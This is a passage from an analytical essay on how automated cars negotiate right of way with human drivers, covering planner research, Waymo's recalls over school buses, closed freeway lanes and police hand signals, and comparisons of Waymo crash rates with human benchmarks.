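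A cautious car can therefore lose time both when confident drivers go ahead of it and when hesitant drivers wait with it. The car that never yielded caused little hesitation, but participants found it the most stressful, and 20 of them called it aggressive. The car trained on human drivers caused the least stress.

Broaddus and colleagues also estimated a "response map" for each situation, an equation that predicts how hard the human driver will accelerate or brake. It uses the positions of both cars over three seconds, with half a second allowed for reaction time. In one scenario where the automated car went first, people braked near the always-yielding car and the human-trained car, but accelerated near the never-yielding car, since it would soon be out of the way. They conclude that an automated car can influence a driver by changing its own behavior, an effect that predict-then-plan systems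 leave out. Their equations are only rough, however. Every average squared error they report was below 1, out of a possible 4, but an equation that always predicted no acceleration or braking would also never have an error above 1.

On real roads, the evidence for exploitation is mixed. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) summarizes a field test by Soni and colleagues in which 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps near automated cars than near human-driven ones. In a field experiment by Zhao and colleagues, drivers following a car behaved differently only if they could see that it was automated. Both results fit Millard-Ball's assumption that people must recognize the car as automated. But a driver who accepts a smaller gap may simply trust the automated car to keep a steady speed.

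Chung and colleagues examined 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo cars in several American cities. They used a statistical method to sort the drivers into "cooperative" and "defective" groups, based on features such as how sharply a car crossed the line. Waymo cars were cooperative in 69 percent of their lane changes, and human drivers in 58 percent of theirs.

Human drivers appear to have cut in slightly less aggressively in front of Waymo cars than in front of other humans, the opposite of what we would expect if they were exploiting this caution. Their lane changes were defective in 659 of 1,706 cases (39 percent) when a Waymo car was behind them, and in 2,328 of 5,397 cases (43 percent) when another human was. Perhaps the Waymo cars left longer gaps, so drivers didn't need to force their way in. Situations with the structure of chicken were rare. Chung and colleagues warn that the data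 contain inaccuracies and offer the study mainly as a method. Waymo first released the dataset in 2021, so it is also weak evidence about drivers who now meet robotaxis every day.

These studies support a modest version of the prediction. People go first when a car clearly yields, and probably do so more readily when they know it is driverless, though people who don't notice that it is driverless can't exploit its reputation. The studies do not show people bullying driverless cars wherever they can.

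### What assertive driving gained and cost

Companies have been adjusting this balance since the earliest road tests. In 2009 one of Google's test cars could not get through a four-way stop because it was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. Google's engineers later made the cars inch forward too, which let a car show that it might go while it could still stop.

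A crash in Mountain View, California, in February 2016 showed the risk of relying on another driver to yield. A Google test car had to steer around sandbags near a storm drain and moved back toward the middle of its lane at about 2 miles an hour. The software predicted that a bus coming from behind would slow or stop. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. The bus did neither, and the car hit its side. Nobody was injured. Google accepted some responsibility and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

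Tesla went further in imitating human habits by letting its driver-assistance software roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour if it detected nobody nearby. In February 2022, under pressure from the federal safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature. The company knew of no crashes caused by it. Plenty of human drivers also roll through stop signs, but doing so is illegal, and a company that programs it makes one decision for thousands of cars.

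In 2025 Waymo told reporters that it was making its cars more assertive because passive ones disrupted the traffic around them. The change probably shortens waits for passengers and for everyone behind the car. Waymo has not published how much time it saved, so outsiders cannot weigh that benefit against any added risk.

In the worked example, going is worthwhile only if the software's prediction that the other driver will yield is right more than 199 times in 200. The required accuracy is higher still if a collision counts as worse than a 1,000-second delay. Braking late can prevent a collision after some wrong predictions. Even so, an assertive car depends more on its predictions than a cautious one, and they sometimes fail, as in the error behind Waymo's recall over stopped school buses.

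### Planning for the other driver's reaction

Researchers have spent a decade looking for a middle ground between constant caution and pushing forward blindly. In an influential early attempt in 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues assumed that human drivers do whatever best serves their own goals, such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and estimated those goals from recorded driving. For each action the car might take, their planner calculated the driver's best reply, then chose the action with the best combined result. At a simulated intersection, the car backed up slightly to encourage the human to go first, although nobody had programmed that movement as a signal.

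This design makes the car a leader and everyone else a follower. If the software relies too heavily on other drivers' reactions, the car will pull out in front of people on the assumption that they will brake, as the Google car did with the bus.

A game-theoretic planner treats the two drivers more equally. It searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Rahal and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for how each driver's options depend on the other's, since two cars can't occupy the same space. Its planner looks for an equilibrium by scoring pairs of plans for safety, comfort and travel time.

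Researchers tested the planner in a Renault Zoé on a French test track, with a human driving the other car. The two cars approached an intersection from opposite sides, and the Renault had to turn left across the other car's path. In one run the human went first, and the Renault slowed to about 2 meters per second without stopping. In another, the planner calculated that the Renault could cross early, and it did. The software found a solution in under 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough for driving. But the trial involved only two vehicles, and each additional one greatly enlarges the search. A busy four-way stop can easily have four cars, a cyclist and several pedestrians.

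Planning also requires knowing what the other driver wants, which varies from person to person. In 2019, Wilko Schwarting and colleagues addressed this with social value orientation, a measure from social psychology that uses an angle to express how much weight a person gives to others' interests. A person at 0 degrees considers only herself, one at 45 degrees gives her own and others' interests equal weight, and one at 90 degrees considers only the other person. The researchers estimated this angle from drivers' movements, which reduced errors in predicting those movements by 25 percent.

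*Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calculates the angle from how far each car advances. If a driver moves 5 meters while the car trying to merge moves 10, her angle is about 63 degrees, which suggests that she is giving way. If the distances are reversed, it is about 27 degrees. The software combines the angle with the distance between the cars and their relative speed and acceleration to estimate how likely she is to yield. The measure cannot distinguish a courteous driver from one who has slowed down to look for parking.

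Another option, which researchers call probing, is for the car to make a small move and see how she responds. Suppose the software initially rates her as equally likely to be cooperative or uncooperative. When the car edges toward the lane line, a cooperative driver slows 80 percent of the time and an uncooperative one 10 percent. If she slows, the probability that she is cooperative rises from 50 to 89 percent, and if she doesn't, it falls to 18 percent. If the car had stayed in the middle of its lane, both kinds of driver would have kept going, and the software would have learned almost nothing. Probing resembles the half-meter roll at the stop line, except that the car moves to gain information as well as to give it.

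*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) describes a planner that tracks its uncertainty about the other driver. When uncertainty is high, the planner gives more weight to movements that would reveal more about that driver and requires a larger safety margin. It reduces both as the uncertainty falls. In one simulated crossing, the car crept forward after 1.3 seconds, its estimate shifted toward the other driver being aggressive, and it was clear of the intersection after 5.5 seconds.

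### What the 2026 simulations found

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu compared their planner with four others, running each 500 times in a merging task and 500 times at an intersection without signals. In merging, their planner succeeded in 94.6 percent of runs and collided in six (1.2 percent), while the best competing planner succeeded in 92.6 percent and collided in seven (1.4 percent). At the intersection, their planner succeeded in 93.2 percent of runs and collided in 1.4 percent, while the best competitor succeeded in 91.6 percent and collided in 1.6 percent.

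A second set of 2,880 runs, in which they removed parts of the planner, is more informative.

| Version of the planner | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its best guess about the driver as certain | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Keeps a fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Probes, but does not adapt its margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Probes and adapts its margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

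The fixed margin produced the fewest collisions and the slowest driving. The full planner saved more than 2 seconds per encounter, but its collision rate was nearly twice as high. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily one weighs collisions against time saved, and few passengers would accept the trade at these rates. The planner is also currently too slow to use in a car. It is supposed to choose a new action every 0.1 seconds but took an average of 0.32 seconds in merges and 0.65 seconds at intersections.

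Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) tested the freezing argument more directly in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*. They built several planners from the same components and changed only how each handled other drivers' reactions. When the car had to merge into an occupied lane, the predict-then-plan version succeeded in 37.5 percent of runs and the probing version in 75 percent. At an on-ramp, the probing version had no collisions in 20 runs, while predict-then-plan, which ignored reactions, collided in 10 percent. Three versions that took reactions into account but were overconfident that others would yield did worse than both, colliding in 15 to 25 percent.

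These samples are small. Mustafa and colleagues report 20 runs per task, but the merging percentages are consistent with 16. If there were 16, the difference is 12 successes against 6. Twenty runs without a collision are also weak evidence of safety, because a planner that crashed in one run out of ten would still have about a 12 percent chance of completing 20 without a crash.

The main limitation is that software plays the human drivers, which larger samples would not change. In their simulations, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu describe the other driver's character with one number and assume that it stays the same throughout the encounter. Real drivers get impatient, change their minds, wave, or look down at a phone. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) point out that the simple driver models common in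 this research misrepresent human behavior, and that no simulated driver can report how an encounter felt.

They tested a slightly modified version of Sadigh and colleagues' planner on 20 people in a driving simulator. The participants did a merging task in pairs and believed that their partner was always driving the other car, but half the time it was automated. Collisions occurred in about 1 percent of encounters between humans and 3 percent of those with the automated car. This difference was not statistically significant, so the planner might have passed a test that counted only collisions.

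The participants, however, spent more time watching the automated car and felt safe less often after meeting it. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of certain colors behaved differently, although nobody had told them those cars were automated. Seven of the 13 said they became more careful, and five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead. People thus reacted in opposite ways to the same planner, which a simulation with a single type of driver would have missed. The headset view had no mirrors, which probably made merging harder whether or not the other car was automated.

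### Learning to negotiate from driving data

Many engineers doubt that anyone needs to write down the rules of these games. People learn to negotiate by taking part in traffic, and recorded driving contains millions of examples of who went, who waited and what happened just before. From these, a large enough network might learn the half-meter roll, what a gap means locally and how to tell a courteous driver from a distracted one.

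Strong evidence supports this side. In 2025 Waymo researchers trained models on 500,000 hours of driving and found that prediction and planning improved steadily with more computing power. The improvement also appeared in simulations where the model's own choices affected what happened next. In the same year, Apple researchers had simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves for 1.6 billion kilometers. The resulting software outperformed earlier systems on recorded real-world scenarios without having seen any human driving. Yang and colleagues' experiment also supports this side. Participants found the car controlled by a fairly simple network trained on human encounters the most familiar and least stressful, and most said little about it beyond "it was fine."

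A planner can also combine learning with conventional methods. In Mustafa and colleagues' probing planner, a neural network trained on real traffic predicts how people will respond to each possible move, and a conventional planner then chooses among the moves, so their results depend on both parts.

Recordings show what people did, but not what they would have done if the other car had behaved differently. Suppose drivers in the data usually braked when someone merged ahead of them. They may have braked out of courtesy, or the merging driver may have waited until he saw them slow down. Software that learns only the association could predict that merging will make people brake, and become as overconfident as the planners that crashed in Mustafa and colleagues' test. Simulated practice lets the software try different actions, but copies of the same software driving together can develop conventions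 that human drivers don't share.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, note that systems trained to imitate people do well in common scenarios but poorly in unfamiliar ones. They propose using a language model to reason about other drivers' intentions and to explain the car's decision on an external display. Their system outperformed conventional methods in a driving simulator, though they acknowledge that language models can be slow and can produce false information.

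The case for learning is strongest at ordinary four-way stops and merges, because examples are plentiful there. Large robotaxi fleets can also record how people respond to driverless cars, which recordings of human drivers cannot show. If learning is solving the problem, standoffs per thousand four-way stops should be falling with each new software version. Waymo could calculate this rate from its recordings but has not published it.

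## When people on the street override the usual rules

Drivers at a four-way stop have no authority over one another, so they must work out between themselves who goes first. When a police officer steps into an intersection and waves cars through a red light, drivers no longer have to negotiate, but they must judge whether she has the authority to direct them, what her signals mean and how long each one lasts. They must make the same judgments when a school bus driver switches on red lights to hold back traffic, or when a road crew closes a lane with cones.

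Engineers can't map in advance the instructions that people give on the street. A person in a reflective vest may be an officer, a construction worker or somebody trying to help after a crash. That person's raised palm may apply to one lane but not the next, and an order to stop usually lasts until they cancel it, even if they turn away. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, raises the possibility that police may send a robotaxi down a route that leads onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. The car must then either disobey the officer or break that restriction.

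Waymo's mistakes in such situations are unusually well documented, because federal law requires companies to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A recall for such a defect need not take cars off the road, because Waymo owns its robotaxis and can send them new software, sometimes before it files the recall. The filings explain each fault in detail, but the explanations come from Waymo and are not independent.

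### Why cars drove past stopped school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. While these are active, drivers must stop and wait so that children can cross. On an undivided road, this generally applies to traffic in both directions.

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the children, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought it very likely that there had been similar incidents before.

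In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars were stopping for school buses and then setting off again too early. The problem came from a feature designed to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature is useful when, for example, a robotaxi is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull away from the curb.

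The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this error. Then a release dated August 20, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved the car out of the way, past the bus's flashing lights.

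Waymo does not say which predictions went wrong. The software may have predicted that the bus was about to pull out. A human driver would know that a bus driver who has put the stop arm out is stopping her on purpose, not waiting for her to move. A driverless car should detect when somebody is waiting for it to go at a merge or a four-way stop, but the same conclusion is dangerous next to a school bus, where the software has to recognize that the bus driver's signal overrides it.

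The fault appeared only when predictions from the updated software triggered an older feature, meant to keep the car out of a bus's way, at a moment when the car should have stayed still. The feature and the update were each reasonable, and testing them separately could easily have missed the fault.

Waymo quickly fixed a fault that let its cars pass a school bus before the stop arm had folded back. In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on too soon. Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events in October and found the cause. The company released a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and all the affected cars had it by November 17. The new software prioritizes staying put for a school bus over keeping out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

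### Violations after the fix

Waymo said that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). The school district in Austin, Texas, was not persuaded. In a letter quoted by GovTech, it described a car that drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo that the district had documented 19 violations and asked whether the company had stopped operating at certain times of day, as the district had requested.

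District officials counted at least five violations after Waymo's update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The count is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the update took 12 days to reach the whole fleet and some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

A later case in Austin is harder to dismiss. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal investigator. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a bus was picking up students on a road with two through lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three human drivers then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"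 While it waited, another human driver passed. An assistant in Michigan answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, followed by the driver behind it.

The car stopped and stayed stopped until a person gave it the wrong answer, so the recalled fault does not explain this violation. It would have happened even if the November update worked as intended. The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant gave that answer. It is also unclear why one "No" was enough to send the car past two extended stop arms. A system could require stronger evidence before passing a bus than before stopping for one.

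In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on December 3, NHTSA had already asked what part remote assistance played around school buses and by what criteria the software or an assistant could decide to proceed. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would make it possible to calculate how often the cars handle these encounters incorrectly.

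In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the company's remedy for school bus safety violations was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) takes the opening date, November 6, from the agency's filing, while Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) dates the announcement to November 9. NHTSA found that most of the violations it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency has not published the total number of violations.

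The fix may have helped even though most of the violations came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks. Suppose it led to two violations a week, and the update cut that to one a week for the next 35 school weeks. There would then be 18 violations before the update and 35 after it, so two-thirds would come after the update even though it halved the weekly rate. But NHTSA's finding does rule out the simplest account, in which Waymo found a single fault and removed it.

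Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a citation requires a person or camera to catch the car. The bus in the January case had stop-arm cameras, but many buses don't. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports 19 violations for Austin's schools and six for Atlanta's. Other cities may have had fewer violations or been less able to record them.

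### When many cars need help at once

The Austin assistant answered one question wrongly. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's remote staff received more questions than they could answer in time. Robotaxis stopped at dark intersections, traffic built up behind them, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* puts this down to cars that did not know how to drive without working signals. Waymo's own account, published a few days after the power cut, is different. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, which is also the rule for human drivers in California, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car asked remote staff to confirm that it could go. The power cut produced a sudden spike in these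 requests, and a backlog formed. Some cars waited for their answers in the road, which added to the congestion.

A small team can assist a large fleet because cars usually need help at different times. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any moment, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Suppose, for illustration, that each request takes 30 seconds, so 70 people can answer 140 a minute. If cars normally send 100 a minute, nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 180, which is less than double, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait almost three minutes, long enough to block a street.

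Waiting cars stop sending new requests, which eventually limits the backlog, but they also become obstacles that other robotaxis may need help getting around. If the assistants serve every city from one queue, a power cut in San Francisco can delay an answer to a car in Phoenix. Extra staff would help, but the company would have to pay them to sit idle on ordinary days. Human drivers may be confused at a dark intersection, and some will drive through without stopping, but they can all make decisions at the same time without waiting in a queue for help.

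Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early years, and that it would now tell its cars about power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively. This should shorten the backlog in the next power cut, but cars will also more often act on their own reading of an intersection where the usual rules are suspended, with nobody checking it. The Austin case suggests that the added risk may be smaller than it sounds, since a check by a remote worker can also introduce an error.

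### An officer hidden from view

When someone is directing traffic by hand, a car has to keep following their instruction even after it loses sight of them. One of the two recalls Waymo filed in November 2026 followed a failure at an intersection controlled this way. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, then something temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

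Neither account explains what happened inside the software, but the sequence suggests a plausible cause. If the software's list of nearby objects records "stop" as something a visible officer is doing, the order can disappear from the list when a truck hides her from the car. The traffic light she is overriding may still be green, and the list no longer includes a reason for the car to wait.

Making the car keep following every order until somebody cancels it would create the opposite problem. Officers don't always announce that they have finished. One may walk back to her patrol car after the lights start working again, and a robotaxi still obeying her would hold up everyone behind it. Human drivers judge whether an order still applies from what else they can see. It probably does if the cars in the next lane are still waiting, but probably doesn't if cross traffic has stopped for a red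 light.

The update may have solved this problem, but the absence of further reports is weak evidence that it did. The update was only a month old at the start of December, and Waymo has not published how many manually controlled intersections its cars pass through.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with closed lanes began in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, when one of its cars drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone on a freeway. Five more did so on April 19. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

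On May 18, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. A passenger in one of them told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge. Waymo found that its software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. This resembles the school bus fault, because avoiding a hazard is normally right but here could steer a car into lanes that people had closed.

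Waymo restricted freeway driving a second time and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 cars. The remedy was not finished when NHTSA received the first version of the filing on June 17. The amended version of July 2 describes new software that recognizes construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may have entered one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that drove into one. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25, and every affected car had the new software by June 29.

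The problem came back in the fall. The recall documents that Rivers describes list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, singled out an incident in which three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives the DMV's date as November 5. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, says it happened "last week," which would fit November 9 better. The three cars near Burlingame may therefore be among the eight earlier incidents or be the three that Waymo dates to November 9.

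In the incident that drew the most attention, the DMV says a Waymo car came up behind a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on November 6. During a traffic break, highway patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind them, often so a crew can clear debris or a wreck ahead. The Waymo car tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder, until the police blocked it. Potter describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

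Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break after he moved to California. Nobody had told him the rule, but he slowed down and stayed back because the police officer, swerving with lights on, obviously didn't want him to pass. To infer that, a driver has to see the officer's movements as a message to everyone behind. If software treats the patrol car only as a slow vehicle with an unusual path, passing it can seem reasonable.

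California's order took effect on November 11 and applied to Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. It said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed May 18. Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo must show that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

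Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, which affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles. The Associated Press quoted the company about the wider restriction on November 17, though Hogan dates the pause to November 18. Waymo continued to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

Waymo filed its second closed-lane recall on November 19, together with the recall over manual traffic control. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and it had not finished its permanent remedy for them by the end of November. In the meantime, the cars stay off freeways.

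### Do updates remove these faults one by one?

The record so far is mixed, but Waymo's defenders can make a good case that these faults are rare and that software updates remove them. A company can correct thousands of cars in under two weeks, whereas a human driver who learns not to pass a school bus doesn't pass that lesson on to other drivers.

| Fault | Fix | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
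| Passing stopped school buses | New software, November 2025 | More violations, including two in Austin in January; no citations since March, according to Waymo |
| Entering planned closures in Phoenix | Better awareness of closures, April 2026 | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in May |
| Entering closed lanes in the Bay Area | New software and more remote assistance, June 2026 | Eleven incidents between October 1 and November 9 |
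| Collision after an officer was hidden from view | New software, November 2026 | Too early to tell |

The school bus fix probably corrected the fault it was meant to correct. The filing identifies a specific chain of causes and a change that breaks it, and the best-documented later violation had a different cause. The June fix for closed lanes looks weaker. Waymo reported 13 incidents between April 11 and May 18, and 11 in a period of similar length in the fall. Rivers gives no count for July through September, so it is unclear whether the June update never fully worked or whether it worked over the summer and something else, perhaps a later software release or a new kind of roadwork, brought the problem back.

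An update can remove one cause of a violation, but the police, schools and road crews see only the violation. A car can pass a school bus because it predicts wrongly, it fails to see the stop arm, or an assistant misreads a picture. Each cause may be rare, and Waymo may fix each one permanently, but violations will continue as long as new causes appear. In a fleet that gives 500,000 rides a week, even a fault that affects one ride in a million appears about every two weeks.

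Waymo's most dependable remedy has been to stop driving where the fault occurs. It did this on freeways in the spring and again in November. In May it also gave its cars an interim remedy for flooded roads, ahead of a final one, after finding that a car on a faster road might slow for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Restricting where the cars drive protects people immediately, but someone else then has to drive the excluded roads.

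Human drivers often make some of these errors too. On the Austin street, five of them illegally passed the same bus that the Waymo car did. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services regularly asks school bus drivers to count illegal passes on a single day, and recent counts suggest about 40 million illegal passes in a school year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so that is roughly one for every 80,000 miles.

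Waymo's cars drove about 18 million miles while the faulty school bus software was in wide use, based on NHTSA's figure of two million a week. At the human rate, they would have illegally passed about 220 school buses. Waymo knew of 12 citations. The comparison favors Waymo, because bus drivers report every pass they notice, while police cite only some. But to match the human rate, the cars would have had to pass about 18 buses for every citation. Even with the defect, they may well have been better than the average driver around school buses.

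No such comparison is possible for closed lanes. Human drivers plainly enter them too, since surveys by the Associated General Contractors of America regularly find that most highway contractors had at least one vehicle crash into a work zone in the past year. But the surveys count contractors that had a crash, not lanes entered per mile, and they leave out drivers who, like Waymo's cars, entered a closed lane and hit nothing. California's DMV objected that the same thing kept happening after Waymo had taken steps to prevent it, and the state's order did not depend on a comparison with people.

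Cars with the same software may also all misread a gap in the cones in the same way, whereas several human drivers are unlikely to follow one another through it unless something about the site misleads them. A road crew that sees one of these cars coming therefore has reason to expect more. The August 2025 release showed how quickly a shared error can appear, since it introduced one in cars that had been stopping properly for school buses a month earlier.

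## Why a good crash record is not the same as reliable driving

Waymo says its cars hurt nobody in the closed freeway lanes. Over all the miles they have driven, the cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, so it is fair to ask why anyone would call them unreliable. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, who compares the results to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. If he is right, the safety gains easily outweigh some awkward pauses at four-way stops.

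A driverless car can fail without crashing. It can break a traffic law, delay other people, or need a person's help to finish a trip. These failures make it less reliable, because reliability is how consistently a system completes the driving task correctly and without help.

| Measure | Example of a failure | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | A car hits a cyclist | Companies must report them to NHTSA, but only Waymo publishes full driverless mileage |
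| Traffic violations | A car passes a stopped school bus | Citations, complaints and recall filings, but no total |
| Blocked or delayed traffic | A car stands at a dark intersection | Mostly news reports and videos |
| Trips that need human help | A car asks remote staff whether it can go | How many staff are on duty, but not how often cars ask |

The car that passed a school bus in Austin on a remote assistant's mistaken advice broke the law and needed help, but it didn't hit anything. In March 2026, another Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). Delays like this rarely appear in the federal data, because it comes from the collision reports that companies have to file.

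### What the crash data show

Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, including those that were somebody else's fault. Waymo estimates that average human drivers in the same areas would have been in 3.77 per million miles. By that estimate, Waymo's cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes, a difference of 841. They were also in 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95 percent fewer that killed or seriously injured someone, with about three of these compared with an expected 58 or so.

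| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

The first three rows are the most relevant to negotiated traffic. Many intersection crashes happen because somebody misjudged what another road user was about to do, and Waymo's cars were in very few of them. This is strong evidence that the cars are not dangerous when they and other road users have to settle who goes first. It does not show that they negotiate well, because a car can avoid these crashes by predicting people correctly or by waiting whenever it is unsure, and its crash count could be low either way.

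Waymo's researchers also published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the first 56.7 million miles and found the same 96 percent reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse than people in any of the eleven crash types studied.

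Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars also led to 88 percent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury than the average driver, according to a comparison described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when compared with people driving recent models with driver-assistance features.

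The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Until 2025, companies had to tell NHTSA about scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of the 736 crashes. Of those 159, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate of 4.06.

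Teoh and colleagues found a smaller gain than Waymo did in side-on and angled collisions, the closest category in their data to intersection crashes. Counting crashes of every severity, Waymo's cars had these collisions at a rate 61 percent lower than human drivers did. The sample, with one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, is too small to show much about people outside cars. The cyclist result is compatible with anything from a rate 62 percent lower than that of human drivers to one more than three times as high.

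### How Waymo estimates what human drivers would have done

No database records how people would have driven Waymo's trips, so the company starts with police-reported crashes and estimated miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

It then counts the vehicles involved in crashes instead of the crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits somebody after 100 miles has done no worse than they did, but it would look twice as bad if compared with one crash per 200 miles.

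NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo also raises the human crash rate to include them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not make this adjustment to the airbag figures, which still show an 82 percent reduction, so the overall result does not depend on it.

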